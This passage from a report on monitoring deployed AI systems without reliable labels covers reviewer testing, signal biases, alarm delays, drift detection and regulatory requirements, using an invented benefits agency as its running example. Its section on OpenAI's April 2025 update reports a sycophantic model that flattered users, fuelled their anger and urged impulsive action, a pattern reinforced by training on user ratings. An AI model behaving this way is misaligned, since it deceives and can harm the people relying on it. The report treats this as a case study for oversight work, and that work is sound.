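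This is one reason the agency counts errors in the drafts and not in the signed decisions. It also has to keep testing its reviewers. It can plant errors in the live queue often enough that a caseworker sees one every day or two, with a safeguard that stops any planted draft from reaching a claimant, and report each month what share was caught. Planting errors also makes them less rare for caseworkers. If caseworkers catch a smaller share than the agency assumed at the last gate, it should go back a stage, even if the model has not changed.

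## Monitoring after release and learning from incident reports

A model that has passed every gate can still get worse. In the invented benefits example, the supplier may change the model, claimants may start sending different documents, or a court may rule that the agency has misread a regulation. The agency therefore keeps collecting evidence once the model is in wide use. It has to know which signals to trust and how many people a failing model could harm before anyone noticed.

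Little research exists to guide monitoring after release. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine reported an evaluation in live use. For generative models, most of the evidence came from vendors and other non-academic sources. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, found that practitioners lacked correct answers to check outputs against, baselines to compare them with, and thresholds for deciding when to act. Monitoring is not much more developed in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin,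 Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Signals and their biases

The benefits agency has six sources of evidence about its past decisions. The delays are invented, but the biases are likely to be similar elsewhere.

| Signal | Delay | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of a random sample | About a week | Misses errors that experts overlook, and includes few claims from small groups |
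| Overrides, where a caseworker changes the draft | Same day | Misses errors that caseworkers overlook, and includes changes of style |
| Repeat contacts from the same claimant | One to four weeks | Picks up unclear letters and late payments more than wrong decisions, and misses people who give up |
| Complaints | Two to eight weeks | Come mainly from people who are unhappy and know how to complain |
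| Appeals | About nine months | Concern refusals and low awards, and only those that someone contests |
| Late outcomes, such as a match against tax records | A year or more | Cover only errors that leave a trace, and the claimant's circumstances may have changed |

Only the random sample can give a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The other signals take little effort to collect because people produce them anyway, and the agency can use them as alarms. A sudden change in one of these signals is a reason to investigate, even though the agency may learn very little from its usual level.

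Overrides are the fastest signal and the easiest to misread. Suppose caseworkers correct serious errors in 0.8% of drafts in March and 0.4% in June. The model may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading closely. The planted errors described in the previous section help distinguish these explanations. If caseworkers caught 80% of planted errors in March and 40% in June, then about 1% of drafts contained serious errors in both months (0.8%/0.8 and 0.4%/0.4), and caseworkers caught fewer of them in June. The agency should also ask for a reason with each override, because some overrides only fix wording and a few replace a correct draft with a wrong decision.

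Complaints and repeat contacts depend on who chooses to get in touch. One participant in the NIST workshops observed that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. News coverage also affects the numbers. A television report about the new benefit could double complaints in a week when the model had not changed. The agency can allow for this by continuing to send a random 5% of claims to pairs of caseworkers who work without drafts. If complaints rise equally for claims handled with and without drafts, the model is probably not the cause.

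Late outcomes are often recorded in free text that nobody has time to read. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system by Coombs and colleagues that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, then compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Staff investigate the mismatches. The benefits agency could search its case notes in the same way, but the extracted labels may be wrong. They are also less independent than they look if the person who wrote the report had already seen the model's prediction.

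### What appeals leave out

Appeals can provide strong evidence about the benefits agency's decisions because a tribunal examines each case afresh, but the people the agency wrongly pays rarely appeal. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the decision itself affects whether anyone learns the right answer. A bank, for instance, finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan.

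Suppose the agency decides 40,000 claims a year and refuses 10,000 of them. For simplicity, assume that every serious error is either a wrongful refusal or a wrongful payment, and that 30% of wrongly refused claimants appeal and win. Between the first and second years, the supplier changes the model, making it more lenient.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 40 |
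| Wrongful payments | 100 | 760 |
| All serious errors | 200 (0.5%) | 800 (2%) |
| Successful appeals | 30 | 12 |

Successful appeals fall by 60% while serious errors quadruple. A manager who watched only the appeals would conclude that the new version was much better.

Appeals are a poor measure even of wrongful refusals. If 10,000 people are refused, 150 appeal in the first year and 30 win, the appeals show only that at least 0.3% of the refusals were wrong (30/10,000). The 20% success rate applies only to the refusals that were appealed. The true share of wrongful refusals in this example is 1%, but the agency can't work that out from the appeals because it doesn't know why the other 9,850 people did not appeal. Many will have accepted a correct refusal, while others will have had no adviser or not understood the letter.

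The agency can pay independent caseworkers for the labels that appeals don't supply. Each month, one can make a fresh decision on each case in a random sample of uncontested refusals, and another can check a random sample of awards. The agency then combines the two samples, weighting them as it would any stratified sample.

Delay also distorts the appeal data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. Ten months after launch, the agency will have appeal results for its first month of decisions but almost none for its ninth. A chart of successful appeals by month of decision would therefore fall towards zero regardless of how well the model performed. The agency should compare each month's decisions only after the same waiting time, and record which version of the model drafted each decision.

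### How long a decline takes to show

The random sample has none of these gaps, but it can be slow. The agency handles about 770 claims a week, and its experts review 5% of the drafts, or 38. Suppose the rate of serious errors rises overnight from the 0.5% target to the intolerable 2%. The experts would then find an average of 0.76 serious errors a week (38 × 0.02), so they would take about four weeks on average to find a third, and by then the model would have made about 60 serious errors.

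A simpler way to get that figure is to divide the number of errors needed for an alarm by the share of drafts reviewed: 3/0.05 = 60. The error rate cancels out, so a worse model triggers the alarm sooner but has made about as many errors by then. To reduce the number of errors made before an alarm, the agency has to review a larger share of the drafts or act after finding fewer errors.

| Drafts a week | Checks a week | Average wait for the third error | Serious errors by then |
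|---|---|---|---|
| 770 | 38 (5%) | 4 weeks | 60 |
| 770 | 154 (20%) | 1 week | 15 |
| 77 | 38 (50%) | 4 weeks | 6 |
| 77 | 4 (5%) | 38 weeks | 60 |

Releasing the model to a tenth of the claims cuts the harm by a factor of ten only if the agency does the same number of checks as it would in a full release. If it reviews 5% of a small release, it will need most of a year to do that many checks, and by then there will be as many errors as in a full release. Early stages therefore need a high rate of review, even though the weekly number of checks may seem large for so few claims.

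These are averages, and luck matters a lot with such small numbers. There is about a 40% chance that the third error takes more than four weeks to appear, and a 5% chance that it takes more than eight, by which time there would be about 125 errors. If the experts catch only half of the errors they review, the average wait doubles to eight weeks and the number of errors to 120.

The agency waits for three errors because a single one is weak evidence. The checks would find one about every five weeks even if the model were exactly on target. A rule of three errors in four weeks still gives some false alarms. When the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of one is about 4% in any four-week period and about 43% over the 13 periods in a year. With 154 checks a week, the agency could wait for six errors in two weeks. It would then notice the decline after about two weeks and 30 errors, and the chance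 of a false alarm over a year would drop to about 12%. If each check takes half an hour, the larger sample would take 77 hours of expert time a week instead of 19.

When the alarm goes off, the experts have found only three of the 60 bad drafts. The agency still has to find the other 57 among the roughly 3,000 claims processed since the decline began. Rechecking every claim would take 1,500 hours, so the agency will want to find out what the three errors have in common and recheck similar claims first, while new claims go back to the old process.

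A model judge can slightly shorten the wait before an alarm detects a rise in errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from a model, using the same kind of correction as prediction-powered inference. In one experiment, a small language model received harder questions from step 200 onwards, with one true label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. Its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm based on true labels alone sounded at about step 530, while the combined alarm sounded at about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest judge tested. The method limits the chance of a false alarm whatever the quality of the judge, but deployers should expect a smaller gain for rare errors, for the same reasons that limit judges in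 testing.

Another limitation is that they measure the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record hides a recent decline. If the error rate of the benefits agency's model was 0.5% for 50 weeks and then jumped to 2%, the average would take another 25 weeks to reach 1%. An average may suit Zhang and colleagues' aim of detecting lasting deterioration, but an agency that wants to stop a bad model quickly should look at recent weeks separately.

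### Detecting a decline without labels

Some methods are meant to detect a decline without new labels, but whether they can depends on what has changed. If claimants begin to send photographs instead of typed forms, the inputs look different and a program can detect the difference. If a court changes the meaning of "household", the same forms arrive but some of the right answers are different. Solozobov simulated both kinds of change in a set of about 590,000 card transactions used in fraud research. Indicators that needed no labels detected every change that affected the inputs but, as theory predicts, missed the change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent, because nothing they measured had changed.

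*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the more careful methods of this type. The method applies to classifiers, which put each input into one of a fixed set of categories. It tests whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data is within a margin *m* of its measured accuracy on labelled test data.

The filter first collects signals of the classifier's confidence in each answer, such as the probability it gives its first choice and the gap between its first and second choices. Using a separate set of labelled cases, it then fits a logistic regression that turns these signals into a probability that the answer is correct. The average of these probabilities over a dataset estimates the classifier's accuracy on it. Finally, a non-inferiority test compares the estimate for the new data with the estimate for the test data. The result is "suitable"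 if the test can rule out a drop in accuracy larger than *m* and "inconclusive" otherwise, but never "unsuitable".

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on a dataset for classifying land use, with *m* set to zero. The filter never rated the model suitable in the about 8,400 trials where accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the new data. It occasionally made mistakes when the drop was smaller. It also sometimes returned "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen by a few points.

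Those results depend on assumptions that a deployer has to check. The filter needs labelled data from the original setting and access to the classifier's confidence scores. It covers only changes in the inputs, and only average accuracy, so it could miss a serious failure in a small group. The most important assumption is that the formula remains accurate on the new data. A model that becomes confidently wrong will get a high estimate, and Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee any false-positive rate without some limit on this kind of error.

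Their answer is to label a small sample of the new data from time to time and adjust the margin:

*m*′ = *m* + Δ_test − Δ_new,

where each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Take the firm that sorts emails into complaints and everything else. Suppose its model is 90% accurate on the test data and the filter estimates 91%, so Δ_test is 1 point. On this month's emails the filter estimates 88%. The apparent drop is 3 points, which is within a margin of 5. Staff then label a sample of the new emails and find that true accuracy is 82%, so Δ_new is 6 points. The adjusted margin is 5 + 1 − 6 = 0, and the model no longer passes. That is the right result, since the real drop is 8 points. But it was the labels that exposed the problem, and the adjustment is only as precise as the small sample behind it.

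The benefits agency could not use the filter on whole drafts, because drafts are not categories, and it has no test set with established answers for the harder rules. It might use the filter on a narrow step, such as whether the model correctly identifies a claimant as self-employed. But the filter is dependable only for drops of three points, which is too coarse for the agency's thresholds. Simple counts may work better. A jump in the share of photographed forms, unusable drafts or refusals would show within days, and the experts could then direct extra checks to the affected claims. These counts would not detect a change in the law, so somebody also has to read the rulings.

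### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually open about the evidence the company had before the release.

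Most of that evidence was favourable. The offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. But the expert testers mentioned earlier felt that something was slightly off. They had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although it had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to go with the offline and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

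The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like to be agreed with, so a sycophantic model should do well on it. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both were biased towards pleasing answers. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it judged drafts by claimants' satisfaction, which a model could raise by paying everyone.

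OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block launches over issues such as hallucination, deception and personality, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good. This changes the burden of proof, but it doesn't specify how many testers must have doubts before a launch is blocked. Experts have vague doubts about most new systems, and a company that stopped for all of them would rarely release anything. A deployer can make the rule easier to apply by finding something to count for each doubt. If two of the benefits agency's six reviewers write that the drafts sound too certain, the agency can hold the release, pull 50 drafts, and count how many present as settled something the documents leave open.

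OpenAI noticed its mistake within three days, far sooner than the benefits agency could expect to notice one. ChatGPT has a very large number of users, and the fault showed in the tone of ordinary conversations. A wrong income figure in one letter out of fifty is much easier to miss.

### Faults that Anthropic's tests missed

A model can also get worse without anyone intending to change its behaviour. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's computing systems lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial restatement of Anthropic's technical account, reports that this fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A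 routine change to how the system distributed requests then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The other two faults corrupted the way the models choose each next word.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance figures did not detect the problems users were reporting. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so the final answer to a test question could still be right. The size of the fault probably mattered too. If requests sent to the wrong server were 10 percentage points more likely to fail, and 0.8% of requests were misdirected, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.08 points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. But the harm was concentrated on some users, who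 had whole conversations with a degraded model because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

Anthropic credited users' detailed reports with helping it find the faults. But the three faults produced different symptoms on different machines, so the reports seemed to contradict each other, and the company had no good way to connect a rise in complaints with a recent technical change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. That limit is worth accepting in many services, including a benefits agency's, but the agency should decide in advance who may open a claimant's file to investigate a fault. Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

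A customer can do something similar. For example, the benefits agency can send the same 50 old claims through the live service every morning and compare the drafts with earlier ones. A fault that affected 16% of requests would affect about eight of the 50 claims each morning. At 0.8%, it would affect only one claim every two or three days, and the agency might easily mistake the result for ordinary variation.

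Seven months later Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time in Claude Code, a tool for professional work that writes and edits software. Fortune (2026) describes it as popular with solo developers and enterprise engineering teams. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traced complaints to three changes that had passed their tests but failed for different reasons.

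On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long waits made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Those results may well have been right, but Anthropic misjudged how users would weigh quality against speed. It reversed the change on 7 April after users said they would rather wait.

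The second change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated reviews, several layers of automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that users had left and resumed, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers have.

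The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic added on 16 April after several weeks of testing had shown no drop in quality. During the investigation, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It will now run a wide set of tests for every change to the tool's standing instructions, and use a more gradual release for any change that might reduce quality.

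Again the first evidence came from users, and at first Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Programmers are well placed to notice a decline because they use the tool all day and can often see when code doesn't work. A claimant sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with. The agency therefore can't rely on its users to find faults as much as Anthropic did, and has to do more of the checking itself.

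### What incident databases can and cannot show

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures from many sources. Rao and colleagues mention databases run by the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A deployer planning a new kind of use may find failures in these databases that it had not thought of. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible.

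Incident databases can't show how often models fail, because calculating a rate requires counts of all failures and all uses, and the databases have neither. If a database lists 12 failures of models that handle benefit claims and three of models that handle tax returns, the benefits models may fail four times as often, or they may be used four times as much, or journalists may be more likely to report their failures. A rising total over the years is also ambiguous, because the use of AI has been rising too.

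The count of failures is incomplete in ways that are hard to correct. Rao and colleagues report that "AI incident" has no settled definition, that each database uses its own criteria, and that the databases rely heavily on news coverage. Organisations have little incentive to report their own failures unless a regulator requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of theirs, and a company that did not disclose the same faults would have fewer failures on record. Some harms are never recorded as incidents because they are spread thinly over thousands of people. Each of the 60 bad drafts in the benefits example could lead to what looks like an ordinary clerical mistake, which no reporter would write about.

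An empty search result is therefore very weak evidence that a use is safe. The agency will learn more from the databases if it asks of each relevant case whether the same thing could happen in its own service, which signal would reveal it, and how soon. After reading about the Claude Code case, for example, it might add a test in which a caseworker leaves a claim half finished and returns after lunch. To calculate incident rates, the agency needs its own log of harms and near misses, and a count of the drafts that each version of the model produced.

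## What regulators ask for before and after deployment

Evidence that satisfies a deployer's board may not meet legal requirements. Regulators wrote few of their rules for domains without ground truth, but several texts allow expert judgement, comparison with an existing process or a limited release. A deployer first needs to know which texts are binding, because following voluntary guidance doesn't excuse it from legal duties.

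### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

The European Union's AI Act is law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered by this date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and notes that not every system in these fields is high-risk. AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys, has until 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital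 Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin. A deployer planning now may therefore know its general duties but not the detailed tests.

In England's health service, makers of health IT systems must meet a standard called DCB0129, and organisations that use the systems must meet DCB0160, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. These are the only rules discussed here that require a safety case by name. A consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*, so a deployer should check which version applies.

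A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), dated 3 April 2025 in AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, requires US federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these practices to an earlier memorandum under President Biden, so the general approach has continued through one change of administration.

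The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under binding law, but it has not settled how to evaluate generative AI. In August 2026, it released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Formal guidance could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

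US bank regulators' general guidance on models does not cover language models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance that banks had followed since 2011. Both versions are based on three kinds of evidence: conceptual soundness (whether the design and assumptions make sense), outcomes analysis (whether outputs match what later happened) and continued monitoring. A footnote in the new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also unenforceable. The OCC, which issued it with the Federal Reserve and a third regulator, confirms in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

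Banks still have to manage the risks of language models under the rules that apply to everything they do, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The regulators' promised request for information on banks' use of generative AI was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The 2023 principles for banks from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority have a wider scope. They are supervisory expectations, not legislation, and they define a model broadly enough to cover qualitative outputs, so a language model can fall within them.

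Singapore's guidance is voluntary, but it is the most practical for someone designing a test. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five risks, including inaccuracy and biased decisions, and draws on the Singapore pilot described earlier.

### What may stand in for a labelled test set

| Rules or guidance | Relevant wording | What a deployer may offer |
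|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Silent on missing labels | Metrics and thresholds that suit the purpose, fixed before testing |
| English health standards | Silent on missing labels | A reasoned account of hazards and of the controls on them |
| US federal agencies (OMB) | "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" | Expert review and a comparison with the existing process |
| FDA discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics | "a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" | Comparison with clinicians, if the FDA adopts the idea |
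| US banks (Federal Reserve) | "benchmarking to other models" | Nothing specific for language models, which are out of scope |
| UK banks | Silent on missing labels | Validation evidence suited to the model, with limits on its use |
| Singapore (IMDA) | "acceptability rules or criteria" | Criteria that the deployer writes itself |

OMB's wording is about showing a system's expected benefit, and agencies have a separate duty to test. The bank wording is about checking a model's design, so even for the models it covers, agreement with another model would not replace a comparison with real outcomes.

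### Tests and expert judgement

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The provider must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. A provider with no labelled cases could use the rate of serious errors that independent experts find in a random sample as its metric, and a maximum rate as its threshold. Declaring accuracy honestly is harder. The provider can give an accuracy figure for facts that a document settles, such as a claimant's declared income. For the rest, it can report how often experts accepted the output under a published standard, and call that figure acceptance instead of accuracy.

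Most of these duties fall on the provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that buys a finished product has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. But an organisation that builds its own application on a supplier's model is probably a provider too, and can't leave the testing to the supplier.

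OMB requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the source code, model or data must use "alternative test methodologies, such as querying the AI service and observing the outputs". Querying lets an agency test a product it can't look inside, but it doesn't make up for missing labels, because somebody still has to judge the outputs. The memorandum's other alternative is to give evaluation data to the vendor and obtain the results, which assumes that the agency already has such data.

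Handing over the test set also risks the vendor training on it, which the memorandum elsewhere directs agencies to prevent. An agency that has spent months writing test cases should therefore run them itself and keep the intended answers private.

The FDA's paper comes closest to addressing the lack of a single correct answer. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares applications to the agency, describes a proposal modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. The manufacturer first runs large numbers of tests outside the clinic, covering ten elements such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty and giving stable answers to reworded questions. It then confirms the results by one or more of five methods:

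- evaluating the device on past patient inputs, with synthetic ones where data is scarce
- running it on live cases while hiding its outputs from those giving care
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its outputs on real cases
- running a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The first two are close to replay and a silent trial. The FDA suggests that a prospective study may not always be necessary, and would expect more evidence when the device acts more independently or a wrong output could do more harm. The test would apply to the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, so a good general score for the underlying model would not be enough.

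For open-ended outputs, the FDA raises two possible comparators: the consensus of a clinician panel, or a median clinician in practice. These could give very different results. A panel that discusses each case will probably catch errors that a clinician working alone would miss, so it is the harder standard to meet. The panel also has to reach a consensus, which the three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues might have struggled to do. The FDA asks for advice on how large such studies should be, so manufacturers don't yet have a set size to follow.

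A model may also be allowed to grade the device. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper would hold a model judge to the same standard of independence as human graders, who should have no ties to the manufacturer or the model's developer. Older FDA slides on grading one model with another list scalability as an advantage, and burdensome validation and leakage between models as drawbacks. Innolitics welcomes the idea and suggests that experts could label 1,000 reports to train a judge instead of labelling all 10,000 by hand. That may work for finding faults, but it looks optimistic for estimating an error rate, because Dorner and colleagues found that a judge rarely cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

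IMDA gives more specific advice on building a test. It tells deployers to write their own criteria when no reference answers exist, to involve subject experts, and to expand a small set of seed cases with synthetic data if necessary. It also says model judges should supplement expert judgement, not replace it, especially where the stakes are high. Human experts should review a smaller sample to check that the judge works as intended.

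IMDA also recommends testing an application's parts separately, since an application can give the right answer after retrieving an irrelevant document. Separate tests are useful when nobody knows the right answer. In the invented benefits example, a caseworker could check whether the model retrieved the current regulation on self-employment before anyone settles how that regulation applies to a difficult claim.

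IMDA suggests testing at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. Thirty random cases with no failures are compatible with a failure rate as high as 9.5%, and 200 with a rate as high as 1.5%. A footnote repeats the Singapore pilot's estimate that detecting very rare failures takes 10,000 prompts, which is much too low. The suggested minimums are reasonable for finding common faults, but a deployer shouldn't cite a test of that size as evidence that serious errors are rare.

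### England's clinical safety cases

The English standards start from hazards, or ways a system could harm a patient. For a tool that summarises patient records, one hazard is that the summary omits an allergy and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a supplier has to provide a risk management plan, a Clinical Safety Case Report and a hazard log that records each hazard's discovery, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring. The maker also has to appoint a clinical safety officer.

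*DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, explains that the hospital has a right to see the supplier's report, including any controls the supplier expects the hospital to operate, but must also assess how the system will work in its own setting. For instance, a supplier might rely on doctors to check every summary against the full record. If doctors at a particular hospital have two minutes per patient, they may not have time to do this.

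Since the standards call for a reasoned account of risk, a hospital with no labelled summaries can still make a case for deployment. Clinicians can judge how severe each hazard is, and the hospital can use spot checks, planted omissions and a silent trial to estimate how often it occurs. The hospital should record how uncertain those estimates are.

Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) objects that the standards were designed for predictable software with fixed logic. Such software will normally pass a test again if it has passed once, whereas a language model may produce different output from the same record on the next attempt or after a supplier's update. This is a serious weakness if a hospital treats its safety case as finished at launch. The hospital can reduce it by listing inconsistent outputs and unannounced updates as separate hazards,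 each with a control and a person responsible for it.

### Release before the evidence is complete

Some evidence exists only after people start using a system, and several regulators allow for this. OMB exempts a pilot from its minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people who interact with the AI can opt in or out when possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. The exemption gives an agency time to collect evidence but does not let it postpone testing indefinitely.

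The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular application, but only if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. A lack of labels does not by itself justify a waiver. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver and its justification.

The Federal Reserve's guidance has a similar provision for the models it covers. Banks normally validate a model before first use, but may sometimes have to use it sooner, for instance to meet an urgent business need. They should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as "placing limits on model use or more closely monitoring its performance". Under the guidance, a shortage of data can also affect when and how a bank validates a model. A bank with a new language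 model could sensibly follow the same approach, but could not cite the guidance as approval. Britain's principles also allow temporary exceptions for models not yet validated, subject to approval and controls.

The AI Act has a formal procedure for testing stand-alone high-risk systems in real conditions before release. The provider needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people taking part. The test may last up to six months and can be extended by another six. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. A silent trial easily meets this last condition because nobody acts on the system's outputs. The consent requirement is more of a problem because people who agree to take part may differ from those who don't.

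*FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the FDA is asking whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which has campaigned for this change since 2024, argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It adds that manufacturers would save time and money.

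That argument is right about what each method can detect, but it largely leaves out who is put at risk. Patients carry more of the risk when the evidence arrives late, because monitoring detects a failing model only after it has failed some of them. In the benefits example, about 60 serious errors occurred before the alarm. Relying on later evidence is easier to defend for a device whose mistakes a clinician can correct than for one that acts alone in an emergency.

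Restricting what a model can do may be a more dependable way to reduce the evidence required. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a device made by UpDoc, which, according to McGuireWoods, calls it the first to use patient-facing language models. Innolitics describes the device as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. The FDA cleared it through a route that compares a new device with one already on the market, so UpDoc's case did not depend on an unrestricted model's ability to practise medicine.

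The position of state pilots is less certain. Mondaq's *The chatbot will see you now* reports that the FDA declined to comment on Utah's prescription pilot early in 2026, saying the matter was outside its purview. That was before Utah let an AI system write initial prescriptions. A state can suspend its own licensing rules but not federal device law, so a company that relies on the FDA's refusal to comment risks the agency later deciding that the company's product is a device.

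### Monitoring, changes and incidents

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must also report serious incidents, which include grave harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reports are generally due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, and sooner for deaths and some other cases. Where nobody knows the right answers, a wrongful decision may never be noticed, so the duty to report has little effect unless the provider also looks for errors.

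OMB requires tests and periodic human review of high-impact AI "where feasible". Agencies must look for unforeseen circumstances and for changes to the system, its data or the setting where they use it. They must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet the minimum practices. These rules don't require labels for every decision, but an agency with experts available would find it hard to argue that reviewing a sample was not feasible.

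Banks can carry out outcomes analysis as results arrive, for example by comparing a conventional model's predictions with actual loan defaults. If a bank uses a language model to summarise complaints, there may be no later event that shows whether a summary was right. The bank would then have to rely mainly on continued expert review to check the model.

Under existing rules, the FDA can review some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress authorised them. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance extending the approach to medical devices generally among the FDA's priorities for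 2026.

These plans work poorly when an outside supplier changes the underlying model, because the manufacturer may not know what will change or when. The discussion paper asks whether contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect and respond to such updates. It also proposes a voluntary file in which a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information for manufacturers to cite. The file would help answer questions about the model's origins, but the manufacturer would still have to retest its device.

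The FDA has not yet said how manufacturers should measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. In September 2025 it asked for suggestions on metrics, data sources and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices* (2025). Medical Device Network (2025) reports that the agency thinks retrospective tests and static benchmarks can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. A manufacturer with a good test set therefore still needs a way to judge outputs after release, when labels are scarcest.

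### The benefits example under two regimes

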